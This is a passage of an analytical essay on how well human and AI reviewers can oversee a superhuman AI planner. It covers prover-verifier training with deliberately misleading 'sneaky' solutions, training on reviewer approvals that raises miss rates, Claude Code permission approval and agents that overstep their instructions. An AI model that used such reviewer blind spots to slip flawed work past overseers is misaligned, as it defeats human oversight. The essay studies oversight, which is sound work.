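In all of these examples, the planner produces only flawed drafts. Suppose instead that 10% of its drafts are flawed, and that reviewers miss 20% of the flawed drafts and reject 10% of the sound ones. About 2.4% of the drafts they accept will be flawed. If the planner first screens its drafts with a perfect model of the reviewers, they will accept everything it submits. Their detection rate falls from 80% to zero, but the share of accepted drafts that are flawed stays at about 2.4%. Screening becomes more dangerous when the planner keeps trying until a flawed draft passes, or when training makes its flawed drafts more convincing.

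### Training for solutions that people can check

Developers can also reward solutions that are easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, would judge correctly.

The prover earned reward for convincing the verifier to accept correct solutions in a "helpful" role and incorrect ones in a "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on examples that included the latest sneaky solutions, so the old tricks stopped working. Ideally, the final verifier would accept every correct solution and reject every incorrect one, even from a prover trained to fool it.

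In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), training a model only for correct answers made its solutions longer and eventually hard to understand. In the main human test, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements, with 45 seconds for each solution. People made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as they did judging the original model's.

After training for checkability, the helpful prover solved more problems than the original model, and people judged its solutions about as accurately as the original's. But the prover's own accuracy rose only about half as much as it did with training for correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax, a form of the alignment tax that Leike describes.

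The evidence on deliberately misleading solutions is weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten people judged solutions over a month, roughly in the order of the training rounds, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. They correctly labelled a fairly high share of the misleading solutions, but the share fell in later rounds.

In the same pilot, Kirchner and colleagues tested solutions from a prover rewarded only for convincing the verifier. People's accuracy didn't change significantly from round to round, which doesn't fit well with Wen's results. One possible reason is that Kirchner's team kept retraining the verifier on solutions that had fooled it, while Wen's reward stayed the same. A pilot with ten people could also have missed a real decline.

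This method needs problems with known answers, which are scarce for superhuman plans. It may also depend on the capability gap between prover and verifier. Training worked when the verifier had roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. The researchers couldn't rule out that better settings would have fixed this.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the tax by splitting the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution to make it easier to check while keeping the answer. The combination scored 56.9%, against 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a prover trained with a method similar to Kirchner's. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to judge, and the translator's training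 relied on known answers.

More capable models may become harder to follow even if nobody trains them on approvals. Roytburg and Sridhar (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weaker models part of a stronger model's written reasoning and measured how much it helped them finish the task. Across 12 reasoning models, the reasoning from the highest performers was among the least helpful. This suggests that plans could also become harder to check as planners improve, though the readers in this experiment were AI models.

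### What a rate on natural errors can bound

Call the chance that reviewers miss a particular flaw q. If a round of training makes each kind of flaw more common in proportion to how often reviewers approve it, the average miss rate on the new mix is

E[q²] / E[q] = E[q] + Var(q) / E[q]

where E[q] is the average miss rate on natural errors and Var(q) is the variance of q among them. The variance can't be negative, so this kind of selection can't make the miss rate fall. With equal numbers of flaws that reviewers miss 2% and 38% of the time, one round raises the average from 20% to about 36%. The rate stays the same only if every flaw is equally easy to miss.

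Reviewers will therefore miss errors optimised to pass review at least as often as they miss natural ones. The miss rate on natural errors does not show how much more often, because training or search can also produce flaws that the original system never did.

The floor holds only if selection favours the kinds of flaw that these particular reviewers miss. Kirchner's sneaky prover was trained to fool a small verifier, and people still recognised many of its wrong solutions. The reviewers also have to keep working in the same way, but a board that knew how developers had trained its planner might demand stronger evidence before accepting a plan. If developers rewarded solutions that people can check, misses could fall below the floor.

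The detection rate for planted flaws could be higher or lower than the rate for a superhuman planner's errors, because researchers can make planted flaws as obvious or as subtle as they like. The silent defects in the Python study were closer than most planted flaws to errors optimised to pass review, since they passed the visible checks just as the programs written by Wen's trained model passed the reviewers' own tests.

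If a board misses 20% of the natural errors in factory plans, it should expect to miss at least that share once developers train the planner on the board's approvals, unless something else in the process changes. The true share could be much higher, since Wen found increases of 18 to 24 points. But those increases come from small models and a disputed training setup, so we can't use them to estimate the increase for a superhuman planner.

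## Time, tools and teams

Reviewers miss flaws for different reasons, so more time, better tools and extra reviewers may not bring misses as far below laboratory rates as optimists expect. More time can help a reviewer who is in a hurry, but one who lacks a crucial fact may miss the flaw however long they look.

### More time

Participants in the Python study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Writing a repair takes time, so we can't conclude from this difference that another five minutes would have led them to fix the defects they left.

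Dissanayake and colleagues also traced what people did before handing in their work. In 65 of the 71 tasks, people went beyond the required checks. In 23 of these they did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In another 40 they tested a risk that came from the task's requirements, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could expose the defect. In five of the 35, they didn't see what the evidence meant.

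In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example might not reveal the error, and a sensible test with a cancelled charge would miss it. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero. Even with another hour, a participant would still have had to think of that test.

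People recognised the defect in 31% of tasks in the first round and 54% in the second, though they did some extra checking in about 91% of tasks in both rounds. Seeing their results after the first round may have helped. One participant had expected to pass all three tasks, failed one, and began to suspect a trap. A board can't rely on such feedback if a bad plan takes years to cause harm.

Their alertness may also have faded quickly. When a silent defect came right after a visible failure, people fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Only six people were in the second group, so this is weak evidence.

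Longer time limits haven't solved the problem elsewhere. With twenty minutes of research per question, Recchia's participants still scored no higher than GPT-4 alone. Organisations also may not use the time they have. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) mentions a mid-sized company whose managers told staff to double their output with AI. The amount of code to review grew just as fast, and AI review largely replaced human review.

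### Tools that look for flaws

An AI critic can suggest a test the reviewer hasn't thought of. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early critic, which OpenAI built by training a version of GPT-4 to criticise code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, and tried to choose bugs that an AI critic would sometimes miss. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, then reviewed the code. They could run it and look things up, and they typically took about 50 minutes per example.

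The critic caught substantially more of the planted bugs than these paid reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the reviewers wrote fewer comments, and partly because they sometimes didn't know the relevant programming library. Some of the bugs were also hard to find.

People who worked from the critic's comments wrote more thorough reviews than people working unaided, but no more thorough than the critic's own. The critic often reported bugs that didn't exist, and people helped mainly by removing some of these false alarms.

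The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, people agreed in 24% of cases that it was serious. Without a critic, a second contractor marked down only 6% of these answers. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's advantage, because the 24% excludes answers in which the critic found nothing. The code samples were also short, with no other files to search, so the study is a poor guide to reviewing an agent that works across a whole project.

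False alarms take time to sort out. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), developers on real software projects adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested and 56.5% of those that people suggested, though some of the rejected suggestions may have been good. But AI reviewers also do tedious work that people avoid. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Several noticed that AI reviewers had found problems by reading the authors' code, and one said a human referee wouldn't have opened it.

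### Deciding what people should check

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked which AI outputs people should review. Their team at Google DeepMind built an AI system that searched the web and judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of matching verdicts as a measure of confidence. People recruited online then judged the sentences with the most divided verdicts.

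| Who judged the 1,918 sentences | Verdicts that were right |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| A majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| The AI | 87.7% |
| The AI, with people voting on the low-confidence sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

People scored lower than the AI overall, but on the 280 low-confidence sentences they scored 71.3% and the AI scored 60.5%. The arrangement therefore gave people the cases where they could improve on its answers.

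The tool's effect also depended on what it displayed. When it showed only search results and quotations, these helped people on sentences the AI had judged correctly and did no measurable harm on sentences it had misjudged. When it also showed the AI's reasoning and verdict, people did even better on the sentences it had judged correctly, but worse than unaided people on those it had misjudged. These two effects roughly cancelled out.

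These gains didn't simply add to the gains from practice. In a later round with the same pool of people, unaided individuals scored 82.7% on all the sentences, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer helped significantly on the low-confidence sentences, and showing people everything, including the AI's confidence, made them worse. Practice may also explain part of the 91.3%, because the researchers had reopened that experiment to earlier participants.

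This approach leaves a gap that would be dangerous with a superhuman planner. The reported scores imply that the AI was wrong about roughly 125 of the sentences it was highly confident about, and no person looked at those. They make up about three-quarters of the errors that remained in the best arrangement. If a planner makes its worst mistakes consistently, a board that checks only the uncertain parts of its plans will never see them.

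### When reviewers share a blind spot

Suppose three reviewers each miss 40% of flawed plans. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given flaw is 0.4³, or 6.4%. Now suppose that 30% of flaws are invisible to everyone. Each reviewer misses all of those and one in seven of the rest, which still comes to 40%. The chance that all three miss a flaw is then

0.30 + 0.70 × (1/7)³ ≈ 0.30

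Further reviewers can hardly lower it:

| Number of reviewers | No flaws invisible to all | 10% invisible to all | 30% invisible to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 20% | 31% |
| 3 | 6% | 13% | 30% |
| 5 | 1% | 10% | 30% |

Each reviewer also raises false alarms. If any reviewer can block a plan, and each independently rejects 10% of sound plans, two reviewers will reject 19% of sound plans and five will reject 41%. If 30% of flaws are invisible to every reviewer, expanding a board from two members to five would catch about one more flaw in a hundred but reject more than twice as many sound plans.

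*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) shows both the value and the limit of combining AI reviewers. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all 11 systems on Litvak's leaderboard together caught 93. If the systems had missed errors independently, only about one error in 6,500 would have escaped them all, rather than seven in 100.

All seven were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak deleted the statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. A careful referee might ask about this, but nothing on the page looks wrong. Litvak didn't measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, so someone would have to sort through about 50 per paper.

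When a document omits something, its reviewers share a blind spot because they all read the same text. Missing knowledge can also create shared blind spots. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments in which AI systems reviewed Python functions with planted bugs. One function interpolated a rate by the wrong method. In all five runs, the AI reviewer raised an irrelevant point about sorting and declared the function correct. Repeating the review didn't help because the reviewer still didn't know which method the job required. In another experiment, with systems from three model families, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the family and on how obscure the necessary knowledge was.

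People on a board can similarly share blind spots because they studied the same textbooks, relied on the same simulation, or heard the chair's opinion before forming their own. In the Python study, participants who asked the agent to check its own work were using a reviewer with the same blind spots as the author.

People and AI reviewers may overlap less with each other. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared their comments on instruction files for coding agents. About 25% of the human comments concerned something missing, compared with 5% of the AI comments. Three AI reviewers also examined changes that people had already reviewed, and together they reproduced only 6.9% of the people's 1,912 concerns. Those concerns included matters of judgement, such as whether a rule should exist, and the test did not count problems that the AI reviewers found but people had overlooked.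 But Litvak's AI reviewers also found omissions hardest, so a board that relied on AI critics would still have reason to ask people what a plan leaves out.

### Checking mathematics that people could not have produced

In the autumn of 2026, mathematicians had to judge a large body of work beyond what people had achieved unaided. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, many on problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. About 290 came with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

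Lean removes most of the work of checking a proof, but people still have to make sure it has checked the right theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the statement is false. Lean would still accept it as well-formed, so a reader has to notice the mistake.

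A true statement that is too weak is a bigger worry than a false one, which at least can't have a valid proof. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) notes that a formal theorem can assume a condition that nothing satisfies. For example, one could prove almost anything about even primes greater than two, since there are none. And in about 38 of the OpenAI papers with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

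The most careful public check concerned quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force. OpenAI gave five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, a Lean proof that the theory exists as a well-defined mathematical object. Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that there were 1,147 pages of other material besides the Lean proof.

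The committee relied on a computer to check that the formal proof was valid. In their statements on the *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), they explain that they checked whether the definitions matched the standard ones and whether the theorem was the one OpenAI had announced. At first, the formal theorem was a little too weak to establish that the object OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. They also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, which no proof checker would have detected.

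Five people found a shortcoming within weeks in work they hadn't produced, which is encouraging for review across a large capability gap. Lean's developers and users relied on a similar division of labour when they came to trust the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. News Made Clear's *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician’s Riemann hypothesis proof* (2026) reports that they trusted it after computer checks, although explaining the argument to other mathematicians remained a separate task.

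Without a formal proof, ordinary AI review was less reliable. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes OSVerify, an AI system for finding mistakes in written mathematics. OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of 11 OpenAI papers that the company's own models had reviewed. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), experts confirmed the mistakes, and the papers' main conclusions still held after correction. In another case, an AI-assisted proof had passed three reviews by OpenAI's models before OSVerify found an error that invalidated it. In these cases, using a different kind of reviewer helped more than repeating the review with a similar one.

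Lean makes such a difference because it leaves people less to judge. Axiom, an AI company, has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of pages. The file that states the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of code. To know what the theorem means, a person must check only the definitions, which are in about 5,600 of those lines, and a computer can check the rest.

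A factory plan offers no comparable saving, because much of what could go wrong lies outside the document. The Yang–Mills committee could also invent a stronger test and run it on the proof at no risk to anyone, whereas a board with a new worry about a factory may have to build part of the factory to find out whether the worry is justified.

### The approval of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft certification is closer to plan review than mathematics is, because a design has to work in a world its reviewers can't fully describe. It also has far more resources than any laboratory study. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) spent about five years reviewing the Boeing 737 MAX, using specialist engineers, simulators and test flights, and approved it in March 2017. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

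In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct such a fault. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had used a simulator to test pilots' reactions to unintended MCAS movements. But Boeing hadn't simulated the sensor failure itself, which also set off several other cockpit alerts. As in the Python study, the reviewers had run a test, but not the one that would have exposed the flaw.

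The FAA was supposed to provide a second opinion, but it had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees, as the law allowed. An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Separate groups had received fragments of information about the system, which made its overall effect hard to see. Many people had reviewed parts of the aircraft, but they relied on the same assumption about pilots, so their reviews weren't independent checks for this flaw.

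Feedback also came too late. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, as many as 15 more fatal crashes could occur over the fleet's lifetime, according to a 2020 report by a US House of Representatives committee. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

One disaster isn't enough to estimate how often reviewers miss fatal flaws. People study the 737 MAX because it failed, and certified airliners as a group are extremely safe. Their safety also depends on decades of accident investigations and gradual changes to familiar designs, which the reviewers of a new superhuman planner would lack. The case does show that a fatal flaw can remain after years of well-funded expert work when everyone depends on the same untested assumption.

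### Which resources change the forecast

Laboratory rates probably overstate how many ordinary mistakes a well-run organisation would miss. A board with AI critics, time to follow up their comments and members from different fields should catch many flaws that one person would miss in ten minutes. The forecast should improve most when a resource gives the board new information. Such a resource could be an engineer who knows the supplier, a search that turns up contrary evidence, a pilot line that tests the coating, or a formal check of the parts of the plan that people can state exactly.

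Other spending does little to improve review. Extra hours of generic checking are unlikely to reveal a flaw that takes a particular test to find. A fourth reviewer with the same training and documents as the first three will mainly add false alarms, and so will another run of the same AI critic. If the planner's remaining flaws depend on facts unavailable to any person or tool on the board, even a very expensive review could miss nearly all of them.

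A company could list its past plans that went wrong and look up how many reviewers had objected to each flaw beforehand. This would give it a rough idea of what to improve. If somebody had objected to most of the flaws, more reviewers and better ways of handling objections should help. If nobody had foreseen most of them, the company would do better to pay for new kinds of tests. But people wrote those plans, and a superhuman planner's plans might more often contain flaws that nobody can see.

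## Stakes, accountability and habit

Laboratory participants have little to lose if they miss a bug in a practice program, whereas a board member who approves a bad factory plan may have to explain it to shareholders or a court. Optimists therefore expect real reviewers to be more careful than participants. But real reviewers also repeat the job for months or years, mostly on work that turns out to be fine, and this may teach them to stop looking closely.

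### One dangerous command per session

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or edits a file. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing these requests with "auto mode" for most individual and team customers. In this mode, an AI classifier decides which commands to block. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the tests that informed the decision, including an unusually large study of human approval.

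A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. They knew it was an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers swapped the text of one permission request for a clearly dangerous command. (Nothing dangerous ever ran, whatever the tester chose.) Testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The published counts imply this breakdown:

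| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If a person had also checked the commands auto mode allowed, the total caught would have risen from 937 to 943. People caught about 15% of the commands auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, where a second reviewer would have been useful.

Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who click quickly may be more likely to reach 50 requests.

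Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands, so the drop could reflect greater reluctance to reject, poorer attention, or both. If they rejected 3% of harmless commands early in a session and 0.5% later, that shift would explain the whole drop with no change in d'.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, and engineers might look harder at a command that could delete their own database. Anthropic was also defending a product change that lets its agents work for longer without interruption. It was more cautious in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Auto mode missed 17% of a set of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and the post describes switching to auto mode as arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully.

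### Approval in real use

Few users seem to be that careful. In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic suspects that many of them approve by reflex, a problem known as approval fatigue. The approval rate alone can't show this, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of commands.

The better evidence of fatigue is that people turn off permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let shell commands run without approval, and nearly all of them had rules broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks disabled. Participants in an experiment can't avoid reviewing in this way. If users caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in the other three-quarters of sessions, and dangerous commands were spread evenly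 across all sessions, users would catch about 10% overall. Some people who disable the checks probably work in isolated environments where mistakes do less harm.

In the sessions that Anthropic examined, users weren't safer than the classifier, even though their own work was at stake. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, so this wasn't a controlled comparison. An AI model graded the harm.

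People treat plans very differently, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval. Of these figures, this one is closest to the work of a board, but users may reject a plan without finding a flaw, because they have changed their minds or want to add a detail.

If 10% of the plans were seriously flawed, users would reject 39% of all plans whether they caught every flawed plan and turned down 32% of the sound ones, or caught no flawed plans and turned down 43% of the sound ones.

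The contrast suggests that approval fatigue depends on what people have to approve. Users usually review a plan before the work starts, when they can say what they want. Permission requests can interrupt them hundreds of times a day. But a reviewer who reads the plan attentively may relax too much afterwards. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent's plan accurately described what it would do.

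### Responsibility and pay

Psychologists who studied automated cockpits had already found that people check less when a machine is also monitoring. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights while monitoring gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right.

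On six occasions the aid failed to announce an event. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, and students without it missed 0.18. On another six occasions the aid gave advice that the other instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Students with the aid still did better overall than those without it, because it was usually right.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick then found that accountability helped when participants had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A company that holds its reviewers accountable mainly for delays shouldn't expect the same benefit.

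Professional pilots were harder to influence. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on them in simulated flights, the pilots' performance didn't change significantly. Pilots may already feel so responsible for their passengers that an experimenter can add little to that feeling.

Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. This finding came from an analysis after the experiment, so it may only show that careful pilots also feel more accountable. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that hadn't been present, so reviewers' accounts of what they checked may be unreliable.

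Merely telling people they are responsible seems to do little. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports that telling users of an AI hiring tool that the final decision was theirs didn't help. Signing an approval form is probably more like being told this than like having to defend one's accuracy to someone who will check it.

Paying people for doing well also has mixed effects. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The effects of financial incentives in experiments*, reviewed 74 studies that varied this pay. The most common result was no change in average performance. Pay helped most on tasks where effort improves results, such as remembering items or dull clerical jobs. It helped less where people already wanted to do well, or where the task was too hard for effort to help.

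In one study, people learned 28 controls that an auditor might look for in a firm. Those paid for correct answers recalled 12.0 of them, compared with 9.8 for those on a flat fee, but the two groups did almost equally well at recognising the controls on a list. Reviewers looking for something missing from a plan have to recall what should be there, so stronger incentives might help them more with omissions than with errors in what the plan says.

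Incentives can also make judgement worse. Another study gave people a formula that predicted which students had won honours and was right 70% of the time. People without a bonus mostly followed it and scored 66%, while people paid for each correct prediction tended to abandon it and scored 63%. Board members with a lot at stake might similarly overrule a good planner.

In Camerer and Hogarth's review, introducing performance pay made a difference more often than raising it did. Bowman's participants, who had no bonus for accuracy, might therefore have done somewhat better with one. But the review mainly covered studies Camerer and Hogarth happened to know, and no laboratory can offer a stake as large as a career.

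### When flaws are rare

Reviewers also learn from experience how often to expect a flaw, and this affects how many they miss. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 with an artificial version of airport baggage screening. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports that their participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

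*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their sensitivity (d') didn't change significantly. Professionals didn't differ significantly from novices. The true shift in reluctance may be smaller than published, because the largest shifts tended to come from small studies.

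Such reluctance can be sensible. Suppose that 1% of plans are flawed, and a reviewer with a d' of 1.8 chooses the threshold that keeps the total cost of mistakes as low as possible. The best threshold depends on how much worse it is to accept a flawed plan than to reject a sound one:

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Flawed plans missed | Sound plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 95% | 0.03% |
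| 10 times as high | 65% | 1.5% |
| 100 times as high | 18% | 19% |
| 1,000 times as high | 1.4% | 65% |

In principle, then, high stakes could completely offset the effect of rarity. Testing whether they do in practice is hard because it requires professionals who believe the consequences are real.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) ran their study, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, in a working hospital. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, who had agreed to take part but didn't know which cases were inserted. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 inserted cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, where half the cases had cancer.

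The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The false alarm rate was lower in the clinic, at 20% against 27%, but that difference could be due to chance. These rates give a d' of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so reluctance to flag cases may not explain all of the extra misses. However, 50 cancers are too few to be sure.

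In the clinic, the radiologists thought that a patient's health depended on each decision, and they still missed more cancers than in the laboratory. This is strong evidence that responsibility doesn't reliably overcome habit. It isn't conclusive, because the two settings differed in more than how common cancer was. Evans and colleagues explain that a cleaner experiment is impractical. Radiologists would notice if half of their patients suddenly had cancer, and a laboratory version with rare cancers would require them to read thousands of normal mammograms.

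The result also seems to conflict with Gur and colleagues' finding that radiologists performed better in the clinic than in the laboratory. The two studies used different cases. Evans's team inserted some cancers that an earlier reader had missed, and these may be especially easy to overlook in routine work. Together, the studies show that moving from the laboratory to real work can change performance in either direction, even for one profession and one task.

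Airport screeners are susceptible to the effect too, and there is some evidence on how to reduce it. In a test described in Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, screeners examined five sets of X-rayed bags, and weapons were common only in the fourth. The screeners were better at finding weapons in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth.

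Other remedies have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe's team tried, including slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare targets, but the bursts also increased false alarms.

A particular kind of flaw can also be rare even when flaws overall are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a phone game in which players screened baggage for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a planner could have flaws in 5% of its plans but rarely repeat the same kind of flaw.

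In the Python study, four of the six functions contained an error, but Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a whole session. That rarity may partly explain why they caught so few, although the two tasks differ in many other ways.

The low-prevalence effect might be weaker for a board that reviews plans. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every judgement whether they had been right, because the feedback kept reminding them how rare the targets were. In some tasks without feedback, the effect disappeared.

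The tendency to miss rare targets can reverse when people judge which category something belongs to. David Levari and colleagues found in 2018 that when unethical requests became rare, participants began to see innocuous ones as unethical. A board that rarely learns how its plans turned out might therefore become fussier over time. By contrast, someone who approves an agent's commands all day gets crude feedback, because after almost every click, nothing goes wrong.

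### Skills that people stop using

An experiment that lasts a few hours can't show what years of supervising AI do to a person's skills. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". As a machine takes over more of a job, its operators get less practice and know less about what is going on, so they are least prepared when they have to step in.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same thing is happening with AI agents, where "oversight degrades the overseer". Programmers who leave the coding to an agent get fewer chances to look for evidence or work through a problem, and they become less familiar with the code they have to review. Newcomers may never learn the job well enough to judge the agent's work. If developers train agents on the approvals of tired reviewers, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make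 careful review even less likely.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that judging a search result is much easier than following an agent through a long series of actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust.

Their paper is a position paper with no new data. The evidence it cites includes programmers' own reports of losing focus and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Neither measures whether someone who has supervised agents for a year catches fewer flaws than before, and Mitchell and colleagues call for more research on this.

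Still, the idea fits the effect of skill in the Python study. If today's experts became good at review by writing code themselves, their detection rates may overestimate how many errors will be caught by reviewers who train after agents have taken over writing code.

Skill loss would be hard to avoid with a superhuman planner, because a company would have little reason to let people plan factories when the AI does it better. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the work without AI. This would help preserve general skills but not inside knowledge. An engineer who knows that a supplier delivers late learned this by dealing with the supplier, and would stop learning such things if an AI took over that job too.

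They also suggest planting known errors to check whether reviewers are still paying attention. A board that did this would measure its misses directly and make flaws seem less rare to reviewers. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that adding test cases to breast screening didn't improve detection over having two people read each mammogram.

### Permission requests and board decisions

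People who handle approvals all day in real jobs will probably catch fewer flaws than participants in most detection studies. They have more at stake, but flaws are rarer, interruptions keep coming, and they can often turn the checks off. Anthropic's 13.6% is a better starting point for this kind of work than the 39% from the Python study, though it comes from one study by a company with a stake in the result.

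A board that decides on a few plans a year could do better than laboratory participants at finding ordinary flaws. Its members would have time to stay alert, and they would have reason to check carefully if they had to defend the accuracy of their decisions. That advantage would shrink if their employer rewarded quick approvals or they had stopped practising the skills they needed.

As the planner improves, a board's work will become more like approving permission requests, because nearly every plan will deserve approval. Suppose that flawed plans fall from 10% to 1% of the total, and that the share of flawed plans the board misses rises from 12% to 30%, as in the mammography study. Out of 1,000 plans, the board would accept three flawed ones, down from 12, but a forecast based on the old 12% miss rate would have been about one.

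## Scoring a review when no one yet knows whether the plan works

The board would have to find out which of its plans were flawed to know whether it had accepted one flawed plan or three. Researchers who run detection studies usually have an answer key, but nobody has one for a new factory. The board can wait to see how the factory does, but the outcome doesn't reliably show whether approving the plan was a mistake.

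### Luck and untried plans

Events such as a flood or a rise in demand can make a good plan fail or a bad one succeed. Suppose sound plans succeed 80% of the time and flawed plans 40% of the time, and a company carries out 90 sound plans and 10 flawed ones. On average, 24 plans will fail, 18 of them sound, and four flawed plans will succeed. Anyone who judged the reviewers by results alone would blame them for 18 reasonable approvals and overlook four mistaken ones.

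Repeating a plan would average out the luck, but to tell a plan with an 80% chance of success from one with a 60% chance by the usual statistical standards, researchers would have to carry out each about 80 times. That is impractical for a plan like building a factory, which a company does only once.

Rejected plans cause a different problem because nobody carries them out. Suppose a board reviews 100 plans, rejects 40 and approves 60, and six of the approved plans fail. To leave luck aside, assume that flawed plans always fail and sound ones always succeed. The board has missed six flawed plans, but its detection rate also depends on how many of the 40 rejected plans would have failed, which no one knows.

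| Flawed plans among the 40 rejected | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 43% |
| 6 | 50% | 39% |
| 24 | 80% | 23% |
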